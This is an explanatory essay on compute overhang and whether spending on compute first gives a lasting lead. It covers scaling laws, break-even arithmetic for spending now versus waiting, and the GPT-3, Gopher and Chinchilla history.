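# Compute overhang and the first-mover argument: does whoever spends the compute first keep the capability?

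## The argument from cheap compute to a first-mover prize

A compute overhang exists when AI developers could quickly train much larger systems than anyone has yet trained. "Compute" means the arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, and also the chips that perform them. The term "compute overhang" comes up mostly in arguments about how fast AI will advance and about competition among the companies and countries that develop it.

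A developer can reach a capability first without being able to keep it from everyone else. This is easy to overlook when reasoning from an overhang. Some people argue that if a much more capable system is only a matter of money, and several developers have the money, then the capability will belong to whoever spends first, so no developer can risk waiting.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process (data, algorithms and compute), plus the people who combine them. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far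 less compute per use than training did.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Two are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A machine doing a quadrillion operations a second would finish in about 33 hours.

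Frontier models are much bigger than that. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 days' work on such a machine, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the model by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. That is about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year.

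Developers keep spending because the returns have been unusually regular. Kaplan and colleagues trained a long series of language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and measured the loss of each one on text it had not seen. At each token a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When the model had the best size for its budget and enough data, the loss followed a power law in compute:

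$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

This is a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by 0.71, a cut of about 29%. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the compute, or roughly a million. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same proportion as the one before but takes ten times as much compute.

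The 2020 formula is now history. Taken literally it lets the loss fall all the way to zero, which cannot happen, because nobody can predict perfectly which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues noted themselves that the trend had to flatten at some point. Later versions add a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to measurements. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use $L_\infty = 1.7$, $A = 1070$ and $\alpha = 0.155$, values derived from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. With those values, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP has a loss of about 1.90. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 3%, to 1.84, and a thousand times reduces it by 7%, to 1.77. The same increases reduce the part of the loss above $L_\infty$ by 30% and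 66%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly calls such a law a local empirical model and warns against treating it as a universal theorem. The percentages depend heavily on which fit is used and whether they are measured against the total loss or only the part above $L_\infty$.

### Why a fall in loss does not name a skill

A developer can't tell from these percentages what the next model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most text is easy to predict, so learning a skill that matters a great deal to users may lower it only slightly. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which a woman named Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Human readers notice the mistake, yet a model that had mastered gender pronouns would beat one that guessed them at random by less than 0.02 bits per character.

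Gwern also tried to predict what capabilities more compute would bring, which a would-be racer in 2020 would have wanted to know. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73. If the trend held for another thousandfold increase in compute, the loss would fall to about 1.24, a drop close to the 29% worked out above. Asked what capabilities would come with that lower loss, Gwern answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody else who did. A few years later, in *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger Dynomight tried to connect loss to scores on a large collection of language tasks, but found only a handful of models that allowed a fair comparison and told readers in capital letters not to trust the resulting graph.

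Some of the unevenness follows an S-shaped curve. Gundlach and colleagues fit such a curve to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a function of loss. The same reduction in loss raises scores a little at either end of the curve and a lot in the middle. The effect is stronger for tasks with several steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a five-step task 33% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 59% of the time. So a developer who buys a large training run can be fairly confident that it will lower the loss, but much less confident that the loss will fall across the range where some valuable skill appears.

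Compute is also only part of what determines a model's quality. Better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is the physical compute of a run multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats that gain as a multiplier on training compute. If a developer uses five times as many operations as last year, with methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute has grown fifteenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest models is growing by about five times a year and efficiency by two to six times. Efficiency matters most for a race, because methods spread, and a follower who learns them gets the multiplier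 without buying more chips.

### Three meanings of "compute overhang"

The phrase "compute overhang" has meant several things, so people have misunderstood each other. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant to them, got different answers, and suggested that it might be better to drop the term or define it at every use.

The oldest meaning of "overhang" concerns running AI systems. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from the forecasting research project AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. The first such system would then have many copies almost at once. Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Training a system takes far more hardware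 than running it. One reader, commenting under AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and could run on about eight. According to another comment on the AI Impacts blog, the older meaning has become less common.

Stein-Perlman suggests a standard meaning for compute overhang: the extent to which developers could enlarge their biggest training runs at short notice. This definition concerns training, and the overhang can be measured by comparing the largest run so far with the largest run possible soon. If the largest run so far used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and some developer could manage $5 \times 10^{27}$ within months, the overhang is one order of magnitude. Under the 2020 scaling law, that much extra compute would lower the loss by 11%.

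A commenter on the same post defended another meaning: the possibility that researchers are one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than today's largest runs use. In that case, the untapped resource is a method, which nobody can get just by buying more chips. Nor can anyone measure how far away it is until someone finds it.

From here on, "compute overhang" means that the largest training runs could quickly be made larger. The race argument depends on this meaning because it is the only one of the three under which a developer just has to pay for a training run to get the capability.

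In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that a project close to human-level AI would have left cheap, helpful hardware unused. Gwern's explanation for 2020 was that the hardware and budgets existed, but rivals lacked conviction that scale would work. An overhang therefore depends partly on beliefs, and one successful demonstration can start to use it up.

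By 2026 much of the compute overhang seemed to have gone. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reported that frontier developers worried they had bought too little compute. That same spring, the Second Thoughts newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described demand running ahead of supply and rental prices rising even for four-year-old chips. Some slack remained in principle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. But moving a chip that is already serving customers to a training run means it can no longer serve them.

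### The treasure argument

Written out in full, the reasoning from an overhang to a race has five steps.

1. Compute buys capability: a larger training run yields a more capable model.
2. Training runs much larger than any so far are affordable.
3. Whoever spends the money first gets the capability first.
4. Whoever gets the capability first keeps the benefit.
5. So everyone who can race should race.

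"The treasure argument" is a label for this pattern of reasoning. It does not attribute the whole chain to anyone, but parts of it appear in print. Second Thoughts reports a story common to aggressive forecasts, in which whoever has the best AI uses it to speed up research and pulls further and further ahead of competitors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a winner-take-all view on which the first developer of advanced AI might control entire markets or achieve strategic dominance. It adds that this view may be wrong if several developers reach advanced AI within a short time, or if espionage, independent discovery or proliferation makes the capability impossible to monopolise.

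The claim that more compute increases capability is well supported when capability is measured by loss, with the reservation about skills given above. The claim that the compute is affordable is weaker than it looks, because a company that can afford compute can't necessarily get it quickly. A company with ten billion dollars and no data centre has an overhang only in a loose sense. Buying chips for a large cluster takes very roughly half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and building a data centre typically takes one to two years. xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but hardly anyone else builds that fast.

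A developer also has to turn its money into useful training. Stein-Perlman, who also wrote *Cruxes for overhang*, describes two simplified models. In one, developers can efficiently convert large amounts of money into training compute, and capability depends only on that compute. In the other, a run far larger than any before it gains almost nothing from the extra spending. The truth lies somewhere between them, and Stein-Perlman does not claim to know where. One reason to doubt the first model is that a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of $10^{27}$ the year before. If that is right, a developer cannot simply skip to the largest run the overhang allows, and the advantage goes to whoever has been scaling up steadily.

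Spending first also does not guarantee reaching the capability first. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that had been able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model costs, and reports that three of them had not succeeded. Success depends on talent, data, management and luck as well as money, so a richer company can arrive second or not at all.

### A treasure and a capability

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, that the first developer keeps the benefit, which the treasure metaphor implicitly supports. A chest of gold can be dug up only once, but when one developer trains a model that can write software, every other developer remains as able to train such a model as before. In one respect they are better placed, because they now know it can be done.

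Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on this point. Wiener thought the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb had been that it was possible, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer". Once that was known, Wiener expected scientists anywhere in the world to be able to rediscover the bomb independently within a few years. The 50% figure is rhetorical, but the idea that knowing an answer exists helps others find it applies well to a field where, according to Gwern, disbelief had been holding rivals back.

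Gold is what economists call rivalrous, meaning that if one person has it, another can't. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous, easy to share and hard to restrict. Chips, however, are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. If anything in AI resembles treasure, then, it is the hardware, especially when chips are scarce. A developer who buys the year's supply of chips leaves none for anyone else. This is a reason to hold chips, but the treasure argument is about using them first.

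Could a developer stay ahead simply by continuing to outspend everyone? Gundlach and colleagues built a model of that contest. One developer's budget grows every year. The other's, which they call "meek", stays fixed at a thousand dollars. Both benefit from better hardware, by a factor $g_h = 1.4$ a year, and from better algorithms, by $g_a = 2.8$. Only the big spender also gets the growth in investment, $g_i = 3.57$. Both start from the same compute $C_0$, and the gap between their losses after $t$ years is

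$$\Delta L(t) = A\left[(g_h g_a)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

At the start the gap is zero. It widens as the big spender pulls away, and then it narrows, because each further multiple of compute removes less loss from a model that has little left to remove, while the shared improvements keep carrying the small developer forward. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment when the gap is widest:

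$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

With their numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after about 3.3 years. By year ten it has shrunk to about 0.09, even though the big spender's yearly budget is by then more than 300,000 times the other's. An exponent close to the one Kaplan and colleagues found moves the peak to about ten years, so the timing is uncertain, but it is less uncertain that the gap widens and then narrows.

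This result may not carry over to real competition, for reasons given in the paper. The models converge in how well they predict a fixed body of human text. Models that learn by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, may not be limited by the same ceiling. In adversarial settings such as games, and presumably hacking or war, a tiny edge in skill can decide who wins. The paper's real-world data are also mixed. Among models at a fixed price to run, scores were converging on the best available, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive and tentatively suggested a constant or growing gap. The paper therefore supports only the narrower claim that outspending rivals does not by itself give a lasting lead on any task where quality has a ceiling.

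*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion but also describes exceptions. When training gets cheaper, smaller developers gain capabilities they could not afford before (the access effect), and leaders use the same savings to improve their own performance (the performance effect). Where performance has a ceiling, the leader eventually stops improving and the followers catch up. But a leader can keep its market position even while its technical advantage fades. It can build its model into products that customers already use, which makes switching inconvenient. It can also use early profits to achieve economies of scale or to shut out smaller competitors. These methods can keep customers after rivals have the capability too, but they depend on running a business as well as training a model.

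*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) pointed out before GPT-3 that first-mover advantages, on which this argument relies, do not always exist. Some research on other industries finds that late movers often do better. A lead in AI might still confer an advantage, for example by letting a company acquire scarce resources ahead of competitors, and a sudden jump in capabilities would make the effect stronger. The paper also distinguishes a race to a technological endpoint from a perpetual race to stay ahead, which nobody wins. The treasure argument depends on there being an endpoint, but much of the commercial history of language models looks more like a perpetual race.

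That difference matters for the last step of the argument, that everyone should race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) places models of AI competition in a tradition of economic work on patent races that goes back to the late 1970s. A patent gives the winner a legal right to exclude everyone else, so the prize stays with whoever finishes first. Training a capable model gives no such right, so the leader has to rely on secrecy, speed or control of scarce chips. The paper also recounts a 2016 result by Armstrong and colleagues that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to take care over safety. If the prize is smaller than the racers think, they accept that risk for a smaller gain than they expected.

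### Spend now or wait

Even where nobody can keep a capability for good, a temporary lead may be worth paying for. A little arithmetic shows when. Suppose a training run costs $C$ today, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor $g$ every year as chips and methods improve. A developer who waits $T$ years pays $C g^{-T}$ and saves the rest. What the developer gives up is the extra profit from being ahead, $\pi$ a year for $T$ years, together with any advantage $V$ that would have lasted beyond the lead itself. Spending now beats waiting if

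$$\pi T + V > C\,(1 - g^{-T})$$

A reasonable and perhaps cautious value for $g$ is 4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites yearly gains of about 1.3 times from cheaper hardware and about 3 times from better algorithms, or roughly 4 times combined. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithms alone. With $g = 4$, waiting one year saves $1 - 1/4$, or 75%, so a run that costs a billion dollars today costs 250 million next year. The saving would be 67% at $g = 3$ and 90% at $g = 10$, so for waits of a year or more the exact rate matters less than one might expect.

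The table sets $V$ to zero and gives the extra profit at which a developer breaks even.

| Length of the lead | Saved by waiting that long | Extra profit per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% of $C$ | 1.17 $C$ |
| 6 months | 50% of $C$ | 1.00 $C$ |
| 1 year | 75% of $C$ | 0.75 $C$ |
| 2 years | 94% of $C$ | 0.47 $C$ |

Short leads are harder to justify than long ones. A developer who expects rivals to arrive in six months has to earn extra profit at a yearly rate equal to the whole cost of the run. Extra profit here means only the profit that comes from being ahead, excluding what the model would have earned anyway in a crowded market. This is difficult, though a company selling a product that nobody else can match may well manage it. The spending would then be worthwhile, but for six months of extra profit rather than a lasting prize.

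The formula is crude, and its errors do not all favour the same conclusion. It leaves out research costs, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge can spill over from frontier developers to poorer ones, who then avoid much of the expense of finding the innovations themselves. The formula also treats $g$ as independent of what developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured efficiency gains may come from the growth of compute itself, and appear more at large scale than at small. If so, a small follower saves less by waiting than the averages suggest, and if every developer waited, most of the savings might never arrive. Lu's *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) makes a related criticism of classical scaling laws, which predict loss from a fixed compute budget and leave out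 time and efficiency.

The cost of a given capability falls over time, but the best models keep improving. Second Thoughts quotes the analyst Anton Leicht, who says that today's best model may be very cheap to match next year, but next year's best model will cost more than today's did. A developer who applies the test every year and always waits will save a great deal of money but never sell the best product. If a company's customers want only the best, $\pi$ may be large enough to make always waiting a losing plan.

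Still, the inequality helps show that the disagreement is mainly about $V$. Few people dispute that $C$ is large or that $g$ is well above 1, and $\pi$ eventually appears in company accounts. The treasure argument is in effect that being first brings something so large and lasting that the cost of the run hardly matters. Customers' habits and switching costs would count towards $V$. So would the loop that Second Thoughts sees at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which early success attracts investment, customers and talented staff, and these lead to more success. Neither looks big enough to outweigh everything else. An AI that speeds up AI research might be, because a small lead could then grow instead of closing. At the extreme, $V$ would include a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals, including states. Anyone who expects that would see no reason to wait a year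 for a 75% lower cost.

The evidence since 2020 bears on different steps of the argument. GPT-3 and Chinchilla test whether more compute produces more capability, and whether developers who can afford much larger runs actually make them. The largest training runs of 2025 test whether the biggest early spender reaches a new capability first. GPT-4 and o1, two OpenAI models that rivals set out to match, test whether the first developer keeps the benefit, as does Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for which we can ask what being first was worth. Automated AI research tests the same step under the conditions most favourable to it. The rivalry between the United States and China tests the conclusion that everyone should race, with governments in place of companies. Compute might pile up unused during a pause in training, which would again raise the questions of whether developers can afford much larger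 runs and whether the first to restart would reach the new capability first.

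## GPT-3 and Chinchilla: slow spending and poorly spent compute

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones wrote in a blog post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that he thought companies could already build something far more powerful. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

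### Jones's forecast

GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million in compute and, Jones guessed, another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about as much again on capital investment. Spending a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 looked plausible next to those budgets. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market.

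A billion dollars would also have been more than enough for a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's. Jones put the price of a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second at about $1,000. GPT-3 took 3,640 such days, so the larger run would cost about $364 million. With cheap consumer graphics cards, the price might in theory fall to $25 a day, and the same run would cost $9 million. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks made that price unachievable, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

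Jones also considered the obstacles to larger training runs. GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, roughly 1% of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in a quarter. A run 100 times larger would need about as many chips as that business sold in a whole quarter, so several companies attempting one together could exhaust the supply. Competition might also deter companies, because trained models have no patent-like protection and profits would shrink towards zero if many companies built them. This is the main objection to the fourth step of the treasure argument, that the first developer keeps the benefit. Jones thought competition would matter little while so many human-run systems were left to replace.

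In the comments, a reader asked whether a company could earn enough before its competitors caught up to pay for the compute. The reply, which contains nearly all of the treasure argument, was that nobody should pass up a 70% chance of being "first to market on a world-changing trillion-dollar technology" to save a billion dollars. A 70% chance of a trillion dollars is worth $700 billion on average, but only to a company that keeps the trillion. A company that kept a thousandth of it, because rivals soon sold the same thing, could expect $700 million, which is less than the billion it spent.

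### Why the money did not move

Nine months later, another reader pointed out that nobody had announced a run anywhere near 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the original post "shrill", and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". Jones still thought a run ten times larger was possible within 18 months, but not one 100 times larger. Jones also still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who held those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

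Jones also identified a mistake in the forecast, which had treated Jones's own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety, but knew of nobody else who had, even among people already worried about AI. The executives who controlled research budgets were presumably even less impressed.

Gwern had offered an explanation in 2020. Google had two AI laboratories at the time, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, and Gwern thought neither believed that enlarging existing models would lead to general intelligence. Google Brain focused on practical, short-term work, and would build a very large model if it expected to use it in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind was more ambitious, but it expected to reproduce the abilities of a mammalian brain one module at a time, inventing each module before enlarging it. It had Google's money and much of the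 field's talent, so it saw no reason to hurry.

OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, and Gwern compared it to a start-up betting on a secret. If scaling worked, each result would attract the money for the next one. If it failed, OpenAI would have lost little, since it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Gwern thought competitors could copy the method fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern checked again and found that no other model had come near GPT-3.

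DeepMind began training one within weeks. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. DeepMind didn't publish the results until December 2021, so for a year outsiders who judged it by its publications could think it was ignoring GPT-3 when it had already trained a larger model. Gwern later acknowledged that DeepMind had changed course fairly quickly, given when Gopher's training seemed to have started.

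Gopher makes Jones's forecast look better on timing but not on size, because DeepMind, a wealthy rival, did respond within months but used about twice GPT-3's compute. Gopher also suggests that disbelief was not the only obstacle to a much larger run. DeepMind trained it on 4,096 of Google's own TPUv3 chips. At that machine's speed, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have taken more than five years, and finishing it in 920 hours would have required about 200,000 chips. A company with enough money on paper could still have needed a long time to assemble that much hardware.

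### The larger runs that followed

The table lists the main runs that exceeded GPT-3's compute by early 2022. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the figures for GPT-3, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives those for Google's PaLM. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes a joint project of Microsoft and Nvidia. That model's compute is an estimate, based on six operations per parameter per token.

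| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | trained late 2020, published December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | announced 2021, paper January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.7 |
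| PaLM | Google | early 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 8 |

Nearly two years after GPT-3, the largest of these runs was about a twelfth of the size Jones had expected within months. For some models of the period, parameter counts were a poor guide to compute. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion parameters, but it used only a fraction of them on each token, and Rae and colleagues note that it took less compute than Gopher. A developer could match the first mover without Google's budget. In 2021, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters and used about as much training compute as GPT-3.

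Between 2020 and 2022 several companies could afford much more compute than they bought. A company that can afford a training run still won't start it until whoever controls the money believes it will work and the chips are in place. The treasure argument leaves out these conditions. It assumes that if the compute is affordable, "somebody will spend it, so it had better be us". A developer who assumes that every rich rival is about to spend the maximum will overestimate how urgent the race is. But Gopher is a reason not to assume that rivals are idle, since one could already be at work without the developer knowing.

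### Chinchilla

The developers who did spend money on compute allocated it poorly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers favored size even more heavily than this, and between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing the largest models tripled in size while the training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens.

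Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which did best at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the model size with the lowest loss within each. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow about equally, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model roughly three times larger on roughly three times as much text.

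The earlier advice was wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement comes as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so when they looked at a model partway through, its learning rate was still high and its loss was worse than a short run with a schedule fitted to its length would have given. This distorted the estimated trade-off between size and data. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, cite later work that traces part of the disagreement to whether researchers count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

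The formula from the third method splits the loss into three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor, a term that later scaling laws add to the 2020 law. The second and third terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

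Researchers at DeepMind predicted that Gopher's compute would have been better used to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting each model's size and data into their formula for loss shows how much of the loss comes from limited size and how much from limited data.

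| Model | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

More than four-fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. With about the same compute, Chinchilla trained a smaller model on more data, which added a little loss from size but removed much more from lack of data. The middle row is stronger evidence against the idea that more compute gives a better model. Microsoft and Nvidia trained on a different collection of text, so 1.99 isn't a measurement of their model. But on this formula, well over a third more compute than Gopher gave them almost no improvement, because all of the extra went into model size, which already accounted for little of the avoidable loss. With these constants, no model trained on 300 billion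 tokens could have matched Chinchilla, however large, because even with no size penalty its loss would be 1.941, against 1.937 for Chinchilla.

A difference of about 0.05 came with sizeable gains on tests of skill. On the MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed in March 2022. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It did worse than Gopher on only four of those tasks and four MMLU subjects. It also beat Megatron-Turing, a model more than seven times its size, on all but one of the common-sense tests where both had scores. Chinchilla was much cheaper to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

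The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and kept a more precise copy of the parameters, both of which helped in smaller tests. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include some test questions, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the language-modelling scores. The full-scale comparison also included only two runs. Still, Chinchilla performed as they had predicted before training it, which is better evidence than a curve fitted to earlier results.

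### Corrections to the formula

The published constants were wrong, though the main advice still held. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training results from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The old constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained it on 20 and the other two methods supported 20.

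One cause was that the paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Stopping early also made the margins of error too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying such narrow margins would have taken about 600,000 training runs. In the refitted formula, $E$ rises to 1.8172, $A$ to 482.01 and $B$ to 2085.43, while the exponents become $\alpha = 0.3478$ for size and $\beta = 0.3658$ for data. This version agrees with the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

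With these constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, and the gap falls from 0.057 to 0.026. Matching Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, which was impossible under the earlier constants, becomes possible with a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly eight times Gopher's compute. Gopher is still not a good use of the money under either set of constants.

Later work has mostly left the 20-to-1 rule standing as a guide. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the rule held whichever figures they used. The exact formula calls for more caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that reasonable choices in fitting such curves can lead to quite different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form of the formula that predicts most of its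 test runs with smaller errors.

The rule also leaves out the compute needed to run the model, which developers usually have to consider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people may prefer to train a smaller one on far more text, which takes more compute in training but less each time the model is used.

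### What a much larger run would have bought in 2020

Suppose Jones had been right and some company had spent 100 times GPT-3's compute in 2020. Following the advice of the time, it would have trained a model of about 5.3 trillion parameters on about 970 billion tokens. Under the corrected constants, a developer who knew Chinchilla's rule could reach the same predicted loss with a fifth of the compute, by training a model of about 220 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. Under the original constants, the figure is less than a tenth. If the first company had paid a billion dollars, its follower would have paid about $200 million at the same chip prices for a model that was far cheaper to run.

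This calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and the follower would have needed 4.4 trillion tokens of text, nearly twice the roughly 2.35 trillion in DeepMind's whole collection. But the same thing happened on a smaller scale with Gopher. A model with about 46 billion parameters, trained on 910 billion tokens, could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute, and DeepMind published the recipe only 16 months after it began training Gopher.

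The capability a developer gets from its compute therefore depends on how well it knows how to use it, and it may learn this only after spending the money. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the race to train ever larger models had produced models well short of what the same compute could achieve. They found the better recipe by training hundreds of small models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. A more patient developer could have done that work before paying for the large run.

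If everyone had waited for a better training method, it might have come later. Until GPT-3 showed that very large models were worth having, how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data was a minor question, and Gopher gave DeepMind a model to compare Chinchilla with. But early spending helped the whole field, including followers who could read DeepMind's paper without paying for Gopher, so this gives no single company a reason to spend first.

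### OpenAI's head start

OpenAI did gain by believing in scaling first. Gopher finished training about seven months after the GPT-3 paper and was published a year after that, so for a long time OpenAI had the model everyone was talking about. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary in 2022, Gwern recalled that many researchers had first dismissed GPT-3 as a disappointing and wasteful experiment. Half a year after the paper came out, the model's output had been impressing people for months and the paper had won a major award. This recognition was very valuable to a small organisation that needed investors.

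GPT-3's compute was also cheap. By the break-even test set out earlier, a six-month lead pays for itself if it brings in extra profit at a yearly rate equal to the cost of the run. For GPT-3, that was about $5 million a year. For the billion-dollar run Jones had in mind, it would have been $1 billion a year, from a product that did not yet exist. OpenAI's success is a good argument for a modest bet that others are too sceptical to make. It is a much weaker argument for a bet 200 times larger, or for a race in which competitors are no longer sceptical.

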